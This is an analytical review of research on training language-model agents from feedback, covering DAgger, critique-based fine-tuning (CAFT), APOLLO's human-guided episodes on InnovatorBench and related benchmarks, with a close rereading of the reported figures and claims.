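He and colleagues also found that late advice can still help. They replayed 72 failed episodes that contained a harmful mistake. Without help, 8 per cent succeeded. Correcting the first mistake raised this to 59 per cent, while leaving the mistake in place but supplying the next two actions raised it to 58 per cent. An annotator who reads the log slightly too late to prevent a mistake may therefore still produce useful training data, at least when the damage is reversible.

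Results from mathematics are less encouraging about training on failures. Hossain and colleagues restarted a small model partway through its own failed attempts. It reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time alone and 77 per cent with the written solution in view. When restarted partway through successful attempts, it scored 95 per cent without the solution and 99 per cent with it. The solution therefore helped most where the model had the most hidden information to guess. The standard training method improved an eight-billion-parameter model by only 0.14 points, and training only along successful attempts improved it by about 3 points more than that.

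These findings may be compatible. An agent that has put an egg in the wrong place can often see enough to work out what to do next, while a student stuck on a maths problem may be unable to find the step that the solution supplies. When deciding whether to train on a failure, it is probably better to ask whether the student could have worked out the correction from its own context.

### Using a person's message as the teacher's hint

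At least one company already trains its commercial coding agent with targeted hints. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the turn where the model went wrong. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the tools that do. For that turn only, Cursor then trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the full episode. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication, but gives no figures for how much it contributed.

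None of these agent experiments used live advice from a person. To try it, developers would first have to match each message to the action it concerns. In the example where the agent kills its training run, the person's message arrives one step later: "You have twenty-one hours. Start it again and leave it alone." Telling the agent to start the run again makes no sense as a hint for the earlier turn, when the run is still going.

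A judge like the one in OpenClaw-RL could move the advice back one step and rewrite it as "Compare the time this run needs with the time you have left." The teacher would score the "kill" action with that hint in its context, while the student would have only the log and the deadline. Since the log and the deadline are enough to reach the same decision, the student could in principle learn to make it as well as the teacher without the hint.

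## Does explaining a mistake teach more than showing the right action?

In self-distillation, a model learns from advice without having to write any. Developers could also train it to explain its own mistakes. After stopping a healthy training run, for example, it would write, "I stopped a run that needed ten hours when I had twenty-one left." A study from October 2026 tested whether training an agent on such explanations teaches it more than training it on the right action. Both kinds of correction require examples of mistakes, and it matters who made them.

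### Why corrections should come from the learner's own episodes

A model that copies an expert trains only on situations the expert reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used a racing game to show this problem. A human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple program learned to steer from the images. Extra laps by the expert did not help, because they were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. The researchers then let the program drive and recorded how the expert would have steered at each moment. After 15 rounds of this, the program no longer fell off the track.

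Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the expert's actions.
2. The learner attempts the task, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reaches.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developers keep the best version.

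Ross and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for it. Suppose an episode has T steps, and a learner that copies the expert picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert would reach. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is at most tε. After its first mistake it may be somewhere it has never practised, so in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

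Σ_t tε = T(T + 1)ε / 2

which grows as the square of the episode's length. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an episode of 100 steps could contain about 5 wrong steps, and one of 200 steps about 20.

Now suppose that ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where J is the expected total cost of an episode, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200.

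The improvement depends on u staying small, so an expert must be able to recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If an agent kills its ten-hour run with 21 hours left, an expert could start it again. With nine hours left, there would be no time to finish a new run, so that one mistake would make the whole task fail. In the worst case, u grows with T, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. The learner must also be able to achieve a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and the number of training rounds this takes grows with the length of the episode.

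Language-model agents drift away from their experts too. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues studied two coding agents trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. They converted the record of each episode into numbers that represent its content, and compared the agents' records with Claude's at each turn. The gap shrank slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

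### Can anyone judge a single step?

An agent's action is often harder to assess than the kart's steering, which the driver could judge from one image. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, object that many actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns its result or the task succeeds or fails. They add that DAgger assumes its expert is always right, while a model acting as the expert can be wrong.

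In their alternative, a teacher model reads a whole failed attempt and corrects only the earliest mistake. The student continues from there, and the researchers keep the correction if the student then succeeds. A seven-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 46.1 on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 43.0 when it copied the teacher's full solutions to the same number of tasks. Reinforcement learning that started just before the corrected mistakes raised the score to 52.3, slightly above the 72-billion-parameter teacher's 51.1.

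Lauffer and colleagues instead let the student work for a random number of turns, up to 30, before a stronger model took over and finished the task, and software tests could then check the result. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these episodes and 961 complete expert ones fixed 39 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36 per cent for one trained on 3,000 complete expert episodes. The improvement depended on excluding the student's own turns from the loss. In the best version of the experiment, the student fixed 40.0 per cent of the bugs with those turns excluded and 31.8 per cent with them included, compared with 31.2 per cent before any of this training.

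Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, returned to correcting every step. At each turn, a teacher model writes the action it would take, and a weighted coin toss decides whether that action or the student's is carried out. The teacher acts often in early training and less often later. The student always trains on the teacher's action, including at turns where its own action was the one carried out. The researchers tested two students on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

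| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student (% fixed) | 8-billion-parameter student (% fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO on final outcomes | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Copying the teacher's successful episodes | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores its tokens | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

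Mixing the two beat plain copying by 4.4 and 6.4 points. It also beat letting the student act alone, probably because a weak student soon gets lost and the teacher is left commenting on a hopeless episode. The GRPO result is less informative because that model trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on more than 2,000.

These results suggest that single-step corrections can work despite the objection. One reason may be that the teacher only has to act well itself, without judging the student's action. A critique is more demanding because somebody must decide that the action was wrong and say why.

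### Training a model to explain its mistakes

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested critiques with a method called CAFT (Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning). A model, Gemma 4 31B, plays the expert, and no person takes part. The method has five steps:

1. The student attempts each training task 16 times without help.
2. The expert labels each action right or wrong. It can see information that the student cannot, such as the reference solution.
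3. For each wrong action, the expert writes a one-sentence critique in the first person and the exact action that the student should have taken.
4. The researchers cut the record just after the wrong action and add a fixed message. It tells the student that a coach has flagged the action as a mistake, and asks it to explain what was wrong and take the correct action.
5. The student trains to write the critique, followed by the corrected action.

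On a simulated shopping site, for example, an agent might buy a shirt without choosing a colour. The critique could be "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", and the corrected action would be to click the right colour.

The fixed message tells the student only that something was wrong, so the student has to work out the rest. In APOLLO, by contrast, the person's message gives the reason, and the model trains only on the actions that follow.

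As in APOLLO, the mistake stays in the context but is excluded from the loss. The student also still trains on its correct actions, at a tenth of the weight given to the corrections. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the correct actions, one student's success rate fell from 60.3 to 53.2 per cent, presumably because it then trained only on what to do after a mistake. Raising the weight of the correct actions to a half also made both students tested perform worse.

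At test time, nobody flags mistakes or asks for critiques. The trained model works as an ordinary agent.

### Four versions of the same lesson

Zeng and colleagues trained each student in four ways to find out which part of the lesson helps. All four used the same episodes and the same expert's labels, and differed only in how they treated wrong actions.

| Version | Does the student see its mistake? | What it trains to write | What the version helps to isolate |
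|---|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | No | The corrected action | The value of the right action by itself |
| Correction only | Yes, with the fixed message | The corrected action | The effect of keeping the mistake in view |
| Critique only | Yes, with the fixed message | The critique | The value of the explanation by itself |
| Full CAFT | Yes, with the fixed message | The critique, then the corrected action | What each part adds to the other |

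They used two environments. In τ²-Bench, an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers while following a written company policy. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that meets a customer's description. They held out 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping tasks for testing, and ran each one 16 times. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Environment and student | Untrained | Action distillation | Correction only | Critique only | Full CAFT |
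|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
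| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Average | 42.8 | 51.2 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 59.5 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight settings, by an average of 8.4 points. Without Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on the shopping site, the average is 5.6. Some of the gains are small enough to be chance, but chance would be unlikely to favour critiques every time.

Critiques alone also beat corrections alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average, or 3.1 without Nemotron's shopping result. The students trained only on critiques did better even though they were never trained on the right action for the mistakes the expert had flagged. Adding critiques to corrections raised scores by about 7 points, compared with about 2 for adding corrections to critiques. Keeping the mistake in view made little difference by itself.

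Zeng and colleagues leave open why this works. A critique may help because it describes a requirement that comes up repeatedly, while the corrected action may be a command containing one customer's order number. The model may also need to recognise what is wrong in the situation to predict the critique, and then use the same knowledge to choose its action. If so, the benefit should depend on the model producing the reason itself, which would fit the finding that attaching reasons to stored rules does not help an agent that only reads them.

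*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* adds a similar exercise to reinforcement learning. The model predicts the feedback on its own answer, and its prediction errors count as an extra loss with an adjustable weight. The answer stays fixed, so the extra loss trains the model only to predict the feedback.

The comparison doesn't fully separate explaining from showing, because a critique such as "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" makes the right action fairly obvious. Some of the benefit could also come from training on an extra sentence, whatever it says. Zeng and colleagues could check this by training another student on critiques that belong to different mistakes.

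### Is it better than copying the expert?

The expert could also have taught by example. Zeng and colleagues trained the three smaller students to copy its complete episodes, with very different results in the two environments:

| Environment and student | Copying the expert (%) | Full CAFT (%) | Half of each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 50.4 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 53.8 | 52.1 | 60.1 |
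| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 53.3 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 19.1 | 65.3 | Not tested |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 16.4 | 62.6 | Not tested |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 15.0 | 58.9 | Not tested |

On the shopping site, copying the expert left every student worse than before training. When students failed, they typically searched for one product after another until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. They seem to have learned to explore like the expert without learning when to stop. But on customer service, copying worked slightly better than CAFT for two of the three students, and a mixture worked better still for those two. Critiques are therefore not a general replacement for demonstrations.

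Copying may also generalise less well to new tasks. Zeng and colleagues gave Nemotron 300 steps of reinforcement learning on customer service tasks from three starting points: the untrained model, the model that had copied the expert, and the CAFT model. The run that started from the copying model earned more reward on the training tasks than the run from the untrained model, but did no better on held-out tasks. The run from the CAFT model finished about five points ahead of both on held-out tasks, and needed only about 60 steps to match the best result of the run from the untrained model. This comparison used one student model and one environment.

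A second round of CAFT, with new episodes and new critiques, helped all four students on the shopping site. Gemma 4 E2B rose from 65.3 to 72.1 per cent and Nemotron from 58.9 to 69.8. On customer service, two students improved slightly and two got worse. So repeating the process does not guarantee steady progress, even though each round addresses the student's latest mistakes.

The researchers also let the expert correct the small students during the test. After one round of CAFT, Nemotron needed 2.66 corrections per shopping episode, down from 5.99, but its success rate with those corrections fell from 81 to 75 per cent. The other two students also needed fewer corrections on shopping and succeeded less often. On customer service, the trained students needed fewer corrections and succeeded more often. Zeng and colleagues suspect that CAFT removed the shopping mistakes that the expert could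 catch, and that the remaining ones became more damaging.

### The critic's advantage was knowledge

When Gemma 4 31B was the student, it learned from its own critiques, and its success rate still rose from 65.1 to 69.4 per cent on customer service and from 53.1 to 61.0 per cent on shopping. The critic was no more capable than the student, but it had seen the reference solution.

The smaller students' shopping results support the same conclusion. All three scored above 58 per cent, while the untrained expert scored 53.1 per cent when it did the shopping itself. A critic can therefore teach a student to outperform it, as long as the critic has information about the right outcome.

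Zeng and colleagues then measured how much this knowledge mattered. For customer service, the expert normally saw the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. It also had a detailed description of what counts as a mistake. The researchers removed each kind of help in turn, had the expert label the same episodes again and retrained the students:

| What the expert had | Gemma 4 E2B (%) | Gemma 4 E4B (%) | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B (%) |
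|---|---|---|---|
| Task information and detailed instructions | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| Task information only | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Neither | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |

Performance fell by 7.5 points on average when the expert lost the task information but kept its detailed instructions, and by less than 3 points when it lost the instructions but kept the information.

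The two Gemma students also did worse with critiques and corrections from an uninformed expert than with corrected actions alone from an informed one, which gave 35.9 and 49.7 per cent. An explanation seems to help only if it is right. The objection about judging single steps applies here. The informed expert could compare an action with the answer, so it did not have to wait and see how the action turned out.

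An expert that knows the answer may give reasons that the student could never have worked out, and there is a limit to what a student can learn from hidden information. To guard against this, the shopping prompt forbids words such as "gold" and "target" and requires the expert to justify each critique from what the agent could see on its screen.

### What could a human adviser take from this?

Fu and colleagues used the annotators' messages only as context, but many of these messages could be turned into critiques. For example, "You have twenty-one hours. Start it again and leave it alone" gives the reason killing the run was a mistake. Developers could insert CAFT's fixed message after the "kill" command and train the model to write that reason in the first person.

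Producing the corrected action would take more work, because the annotator tells the agent how to recover from a mistake, while CAFT's correction replaces the mistake. If critiques provide most of the benefit, developers could perhaps omit the correction. That would save human advisers time, since they can usually write a sentence faster than an exact command.

Actions that receive no feedback are harder to interpret. CAFT's expert reviewed every action, so any action it left unchanged was probably acceptable. In APOLLO, an action without a message may have been good, or nobody may have seen it. Developers would still need something like APOLLO's judge to decide which actions without messages are worth keeping.

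The ablation also suggests giving annotators better information before refining how they write. For customer service, developers could show them the reference solution. A 30-hour research task has no list of correct actions, but an annotator who reads the record afterwards at least knows the outcome, as Lyu and colleagues' teacher did. An annotator giving advice during the episode has less information. Annotators could therefore send a short message in time to save the run and write the critique once they know the result.

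All of this assumes that people's critiques would work as well as a model's. CAFT's expert, Gemma 4 31B, wrote every critique in the same form. It also belonged to the same family as three of the four students, which may have made its sentences easier for them to learn. People write less uniformly and get tired. Zeng and colleagues suggest using feedback from real users but have not tried it. In the customer-service tests, the same model also played the customer and judged whether the agent had given any information the task required, so the expert may have had an unusually good idea of what would pass.

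The episodes were also short, with at most 40 agent turns, and the held-out tasks came from the same environments as the training tasks. For example, the airline policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a paid change. A student that learned this from a critique could use it on any held-out airline task where a customer wants such a change. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the student would also learn to follow a different company's policy.

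## Do agents trained on guided episodes do better on new tasks?

Almost all the evidence on whether training with advice from real people helps on new tasks comes from APOLLO. Fu and colleagues trained GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, on guided episodes from 18 research tasks, then tested it without an adviser on the 20 tasks in InnovatorBench. It averaged 21.86 points, compared with 11.85 before training and 12.66 after training on unguided episodes. Guidance therefore seems to have added about nine points, but the gain varies widely across kinds of task and depends heavily on individual tasks.

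### How InnovatorBench scores an agent

Wu and colleagues built each task from a published AI paper and its code, after removing the paper's main new idea from the code. The agent receives a description, data, models and computers, and has to find a method that does at least as well as the paper's. In one task, it has to choose 800 of 10,000 maths problems to train a model on. In another, it has to design a loss function that keeps a model's answers varied during reinforcement learning.

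Thirteen annotators prepared the tasks, spending between three days and two weeks on each. They usually took the original model's result as the baseline, b, and reproduced the paper's method to get a reference result, r. An agent whose result is x then scores roughly

score = 80 × (x − b) / (r − b)

Suppose the original model answers 30 per cent of the test questions correctly and the paper's method raises this to 50 per cent. An agent that reaches 35 per cent has made a quarter of that gain and gets 20 points. The guided model's score of 21.86 therefore also puts it about a quarter of the way from the original model to the published method. Output in the wrong format scores zero.

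The agent can submit its work three times, and it sees its score on the test data each time. Its work is evaluated once more when it finishes. The final score comes from that last evaluation, and the best score is the highest from any evaluation. The two can differ a lot. On a task about medical exam questions, the untrained GLM-4.5 had a best score of 37.97 but a final score of 8.55. The scores below are final scores unless noted otherwise.

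### The headline percentages

Fu and colleagues claim in their abstract an improvement of more than 50 per cent over the untrained model and 28 per cent over the unguided one. The improvements calculated from their results tables are larger, at 84 and 73 per cent. No comparison between their averages gives 28 per cent, though the guided model's best scores with and without masking differ by 29 per cent. They do not explain the 28 per cent figure, which may come from an earlier draft.

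Two of their other claims are only partly true. They write that the guided model beat the unguided one in every category, but the two tied on building workflows. They also write that masking helped in five of the six categories. That is true of the best scores, but in the final scores masking helped in only four.

### Where the extra points came from

The categories contain different numbers of tasks, so a fair breakdown has to weight them by size. In data augmentation, for example, the guided model led the unguided one by 16.40 points on each of five tasks, or 82 points in total. That is about 45 per cent of its 184-point lead summed over all 20 tasks.

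| Category (test tasks) | Untrained | Unguided, masked | Guided, unmasked | Guided, masked | Share of the gain from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or creating data (4) | 15.29 | 15.63 | 37.22 | 27.33 | 25% |
| Filtering data (3) | 5.16 | 37.74 | 24.19 | 40.32 | 4% |
| Augmenting data (5) | 25.49 | 6.87 | 23.20 | 23.27 | 45% |
| Designing a loss (3) | 7.63 | 7.70 | 1.82 | 21.48 | 22% |
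| Designing a reward (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 3.09 | 3% |
| Building a workflow (3) | 3.33 | 6.67 | 8.55 | 6.67 | 0% |
| All (20) | 11.85 | 12.66 | 18.46 | 21.86 | |

In data augmentation, the category with the largest share, the model scored 25.49 before any training, 6.87 after training on Claude's unguided episodes, and about 23 after training on guided ones. Guidance prevented most of the drop but did not make the model better at augmenting data than it was before training.

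Most of the harm may have come from one task. The untrained GLM-4.5 earned 85.15 of its 127 points in this category by training a model to understand the covers of scientific journals, a task on which Claude scored zero. The unguided student earned only 34 points in the whole category, so it must have lost at least 50 on that task. It may have learned Claude's less successful approach, or it may have had one bad run. Fu and colleagues do not publish scores for each task, but the two guided models were trained separately and neither had such a large drop, so a lucky run by one of them is a less likely explanation for the difference.

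The result for data filtering is almost the opposite. Just over half of the guided model's improvement over the untrained model came from filtering, but the unguided model improved nearly as much on that task. Fu and colleagues note that the guided model beat Claude at filtering and suggest that human feedback contributed to this, but the unguided model also beat Claude, scoring 37.74 to Claude's 30.89.

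A likely explanation is that Claude's own episodes already contained the right example, so a student model could learn from them without human advice. On the test task of choosing 800 maths problems, Claude scored 81.37 and the untrained GLM-4.5 scored zero. One of the training tasks also asks for 800 maths problems, chosen from 4,905 candidates, along with their answers.

Filtering raised the unguided model's overall average by about 4.9 points and augmentation lowered it by about 4.7, so its average of 12.66 doesn't mean that imitation taught it nothing.

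Guidance helped most convincingly with finding or creating data. Both guided models, at 27.33 and 37.22, scored well above the untrained model and the unguided one, which scored just over 15. Part of the lead over the untrained model comes from the medical exam task, where that model ended with a worse version than one it had submitted earlier. On best scores, the masked guided model leads the untrained model by 27.50 to 22.65. The lead over the unguided model remains, because that model's best and final scores were the same.

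### One task in an unfamiliar framework

Fu and colleagues base their main claim about transfer on task 15, which asks for a new way to train a model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. The agent has to write a loss that sets the required margin between the two answers according to how clear the preference is. The task uses alignment-handbook, a framework absent from the agent's training set. The model scored 22.90 before training on guided episodes and 75.69 after, close to the reference score of about 80.

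That is a large improvement, but all of the guided model's success at designing losses came from this one task. Its best scores on the three tasks in the category averaged 25.23, for a total of 75.69, so the other two tasks must have scored zero. The 75.69 is also a best score, not a final one. The final average of 21.48 implies that the model finished task 15 with 64.44, so the like-for-like rise is from 22.90 to 64.44.

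Familiarity with a framework doesn't explain the pattern. The model succeeded in the framework it had never practised with, but scored zero on two other tasks. One of these uses LLaMA-Factory, the framework in the annotators' example of good advice, and the other uses verl, which appears in at least one training task.

Task 15 was less new in other respects. One training task also required a preference-based loss, meant to transfer good behaviour from a weak model to a stronger one. A model trained on that task could apply the same general approach in a different framework. Fu and colleagues similarly credit the way algorithms generalise across related tasks. The untrained model scored 22.90, so it could already get alignment-handbook to run. This looks like near transfer from one preference loss to another, made harder by new software.

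Guidance probably contributed to this result, since the unguided model scored at most 23.10 on this task. But the guided model trained on the same episodes without masking scored at most 5.46, which is worse than with no training. Either masking was essential on this task, or luck played a large part in at least one of the runs.

Leaving out task 15 affects the two comparisons very differently. The figures below are ranges because Fu and colleagues published only category averages for the comparison models.

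| Model | Average, all 20 tasks | Average without task 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided, masked | 21.86 | 19.62 |
| Guided, unmasked | 18.46 | 19.15 to 19.43 |
| Unguided, masked | 12.66 | 12.11 to 13.33 |
| Untrained | 11.85 | 11.27 |

Without one task, guidance still leads by 6.3 to 7.5 points, but the benefit of masking shrinks from 3.4 points to less than half a point. The evidence that APOLLO's filter helped therefore depends almost entirely on that task.

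### How new were the other tasks?

Fu and colleagues say that ten training tasks share a background paper with a test task. Their task table contains an eleventh, which is one of the closest matches. This training task and its test counterpart both use a paper on graduate-level exam questions. The training task asks the agent to enrich a set of scientific reasoning data and fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. The test task asks for nearly the same thing with Qwen2.5-7B, and both allow 48 hours on eight GPUs.

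Other pairs of training and test tasks differ more. In one pair, both tasks came from a paper about training a model to use a search engine, but the test task was to design a reward and the training task was to build a question-answering workflow. This pair clearly meets Fu and colleagues' rule that training and test should differ at the level of the task.

Of the 20 test tasks, 11 come from papers that also supplied training tasks. These include all four tasks on finding or creating data, the category where guidance helped most convincingly. One paper supplied all four, as well as all four training tasks in that category. The agent was trained on finding data for translating Moroccan Arabic into English and English into Luganda, then tested on finding data for medical translation between English and Tamil. Advice on where to look for translated text, or how to check its quality, could easily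 carry over.

This overlap can't by itself explain why the guided model beat the unguided one, because both trained on the same 18 tasks. But it limits what we can conclude about how far the advice generalises. Separate averages for the 11 related tasks and the other nine would be more informative than the overall score.

The researchers also knew a good deal about how agents fail on this benchmark, since several people worked on both projects. Besides the impatient agent, Wu and colleagues illustrate three failures: launching a training run on GPUs that a forgotten job was still using, choosing the slow transformers library, and filling in fixed templates where the task called for reasoning. APOLLO's filter guards against all of these except the forgotten job.

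The unguided model's data presumably went through the same filter, so those rules can't explain the gap between the two models. But the annotators may have known about the same failures. If they did, they were partly coaching the model for this test, and the method might work less well on a benchmark they had never seen.

### How much could be luck?

Fu and colleagues report no repeated training runs or tests. This matters because the score on a single task can swing from zero to more than 80, which moves the average by over four points. For example, when Wu and colleagues gave Claude the reference solution as a hint, its score on a task about tracking people's changing mental states fell from 86.34 to 5.00.

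The published scores for the untrained GLM-4.5 and Claude allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Claude led by 12.2 points on average, but it was 81 points ahead on two tasks and 85 points behind on another. The differences have a standard deviation of about 35 points, which gives a standard error of 7.8 points when divided by the square root of 20. The average difference could easily move by about that much with another set of tasks and runs.

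If the guided and unguided models differ as unevenly as that, their 9.2-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because the two models started from the same weights and trained on the same tasks, so they may tend to succeed and fail together. Fu and colleagues could settle this part of the question without new experiments by publishing the 20 pairs of scores.

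The unmasked guided model also beat the unguided one, by 5.8 points, which is some further evidence that guidance helps. But both comparisons use the same unguided model, so if it scored low on the journal covers by chance, guidance would look better than it is in both. The two guided models also learned from the same episodes, with advice from the same two annotators, so the results can't show how much depends on who gives the advice.

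### What the trained model did differently

The trained model's behaviour suggests what it may have learned. It waited for long jobs to finish, and on one data augmentation task it split the work of generating examples between two machines. The untrained GLM-4.5 killed its job too early and fell back on fixed templates, which made its training data repetitive, and the training failed.

On a data-cleaning task, the trained model changed its filtering strategy after each evaluation and ended with 13.84 points. The untrained model didn't act on a poor score, relied on measurements it had designed itself, and stopped early.

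The untrained GLM-4.5 worked for an average of 1.92 hours per task, although the limits ranged from 5 to 48 hours, which left plenty of room for this kind of improvement. Its longest run, 8.45 hours, also produced its highest score. Fu and colleagues plotted the average score against working time, counting a task as zero until the agent's first submission. The trained and untrained models scored about the same for the first four hours. The untrained model then levelled off, while the trained one kept improving until hour 16.

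The unmasked guided model led for the first eight hours and then fell behind, so a test with an eight-hour limit would have favoured training without the filter.

Habits such as waiting for a job to finish and revising after a poor result could help with many kinds of work, so they are better candidates for far transfer than knowledge of a dataset or a template. But Fu and colleagues chose these examples, and did not count how often each model waited or revised across the 20 tasks. The case studies also compare the guided model only with the untrained one. The unguided model also waited, during a 31-hour run with a slow library, but failed to identify that the wait was unnecessary.

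Revising also helps more on InnovatorBench than it would in much real work, because after a submission an agent can revise in response to its score on the test data, which a researcher with a new problem would not have. The guided model did not reliably keep its best version. On building workflows, its best scores averaged 16.83 but its final scores averaged only 6.67.

### Outside machine-learning research

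APOLLO tested its model only on machine-learning research. The closest evidence on other tasks comes from *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a related project by an overlapping group. It trained GLM-4.5 on only 78 episodes in which four PhD students worked with GPT-5 on software and research projects. The students replied as the work went along and repeated each project until it succeeded. Unlike APOLLO's annotators, they collaborated with the model in conversation.

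The main test was AgencyBench, a set of ten software and research projects much like those in the training data. Xiao and colleagues also ran seven tests of other skills, including customer service, short programming problems, data science and scientific computing. The right-hand column gives each model's simple average across those seven tests.

| Training data for GLM-4.5 | AgencyBench | Average of seven other tests |
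|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| 78 episodes with human collaborators | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| 260 episodes from CC-Bench | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| 7,610 web-agent episodes | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| 10,000 coding-agent episodes | 47.8 | 38.0 |

Training on the 78 episodes added 28.4 points on AgencyBench but an average of only 3.5 on the seven other tests. Xiao and colleagues report a larger improvement in generalisation, from 43.0 to 57.2, but their average includes AgencyBench. Without the command-line tools used in training, the improvement on the seven other tests was about one point. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air also improved mainly on AgencyBench, from 17.0 to 34.3, while its average on the other tests rose by less than a point.

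Even the result on AgencyBench may overstate how well the model handles new projects. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the kind of request they collected with a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, and AgencyBench also contains a Gomoku project. It is unclear whether the example request was in the training set.

Unlike the two largest datasets, the small one didn't make GLM-4.5 worse at the seven other tests. But the study didn't train any model on episodes of GPT-5 working alone on the same 78 projects, so the comparison can't show whether the students' replies were the reason. The episodes also came from a strong model and always ended in success, and either could explain the result.

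### What came next

No published study appears to have repeated APOLLO's comparison of guided and unguided training.

Later work on long tasks has mostly looked for other sources of good episodes. *daVinci-Agency*, from the same group, uses chains of pull requests, which already contain a form of correction because later changes build on and repair earlier ones. Fine-tuning on 239 such examples beat fine-tuning on much larger datasets, with substantial gains on SWE-bench and on Toolathlon, a test of tool use.

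*KLong* (2026) combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning papers. The agent's score rose steadily during training, as did the number of turns it took. On one task, the trained agent took many turns while reading the paper and writing code, and far fewer once its experiments were running. This resembles the patience that Fu and colleagues attribute to human guidance.

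Neither project included a guided model for comparison, so human guidance might still have helped. But their results suggest that Claude's unguided episodes are a weak baseline for judging guidance. A developer with the same budget could instead mine existing projects, pay for reinforcement learning, or collect many attempts from a stronger model and keep the best.

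## Does this training make a model easier to correct?

Fu and colleagues tested their agents without an adviser, so their results can't show whether training on guided episodes made the agents better at taking advice. Such a test would not detect an improvement if, for example, an agent still killed its ten-hour run on every new task but needed one message instead of three to correct the mistake.

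### Two ways to need fewer corrections

Suppose a model succeeds at its first attempt with probability p, and each correction after a failure works with probability r. It then needs an average of

(1 − p) / r

corrections per task. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.4, that is two. Raising p to 0.6 would halve the number, and so would raising r to 0.8, but only a higher r makes the model easier to correct.

More skilled models generally need fewer corrections. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 recorded coding sessions as tests, with a language model playing each user. Seven coding models needed between 1.38 and 2.17 corrections per task, with gentle nudges counting as a fifth of a correction. Across the models, the number of corrections had a correlation of −0.92 with the share of runs that succeeded.

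In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately. They gave 12 recent models 61 software tasks, while an automatic feedback generator added requirements and reported failures. Grok 4.6 recovered from failures most often, but it was also the most likely to break working features. It received 2.82 failure reports per task, the second most of any model, so ranking the models by number of failure reports would have put it near the bottom despite its recovery rate.

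### Teaching robots through chat

In the founding experiment on teachability, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 35 people teach robots by chat. The study covered five kinds of simulated robot and 78 tasks, 51 for training and 27 for testing. Google's PaLM 2-S wrote code that set the robot's goal, and the user watched the result and gave feedback. A session failed if the robot still hadn't done the task after seven rounds of feedback.

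The researchers trained the model on 299 successful sessions, along with reworded copies. It learned to predict the rest of a session from any point, including what the user would say next. (APOLLO's loss, by contrast, leaves out the person's messages.) They called the method Language Model Predictive Control, after a technique in robotics where a controller plans several steps ahead, takes one and then plans again. After each message from the user, it works like this:

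1. The model generates eight possible continuations of the session, writing both the robot's code and the user's replies.
2. The system picks the continuation that reaches success in the fewest turns, or a random one if none reaches success.
3. The robot runs the first piece of code from that continuation, and the real user replies.

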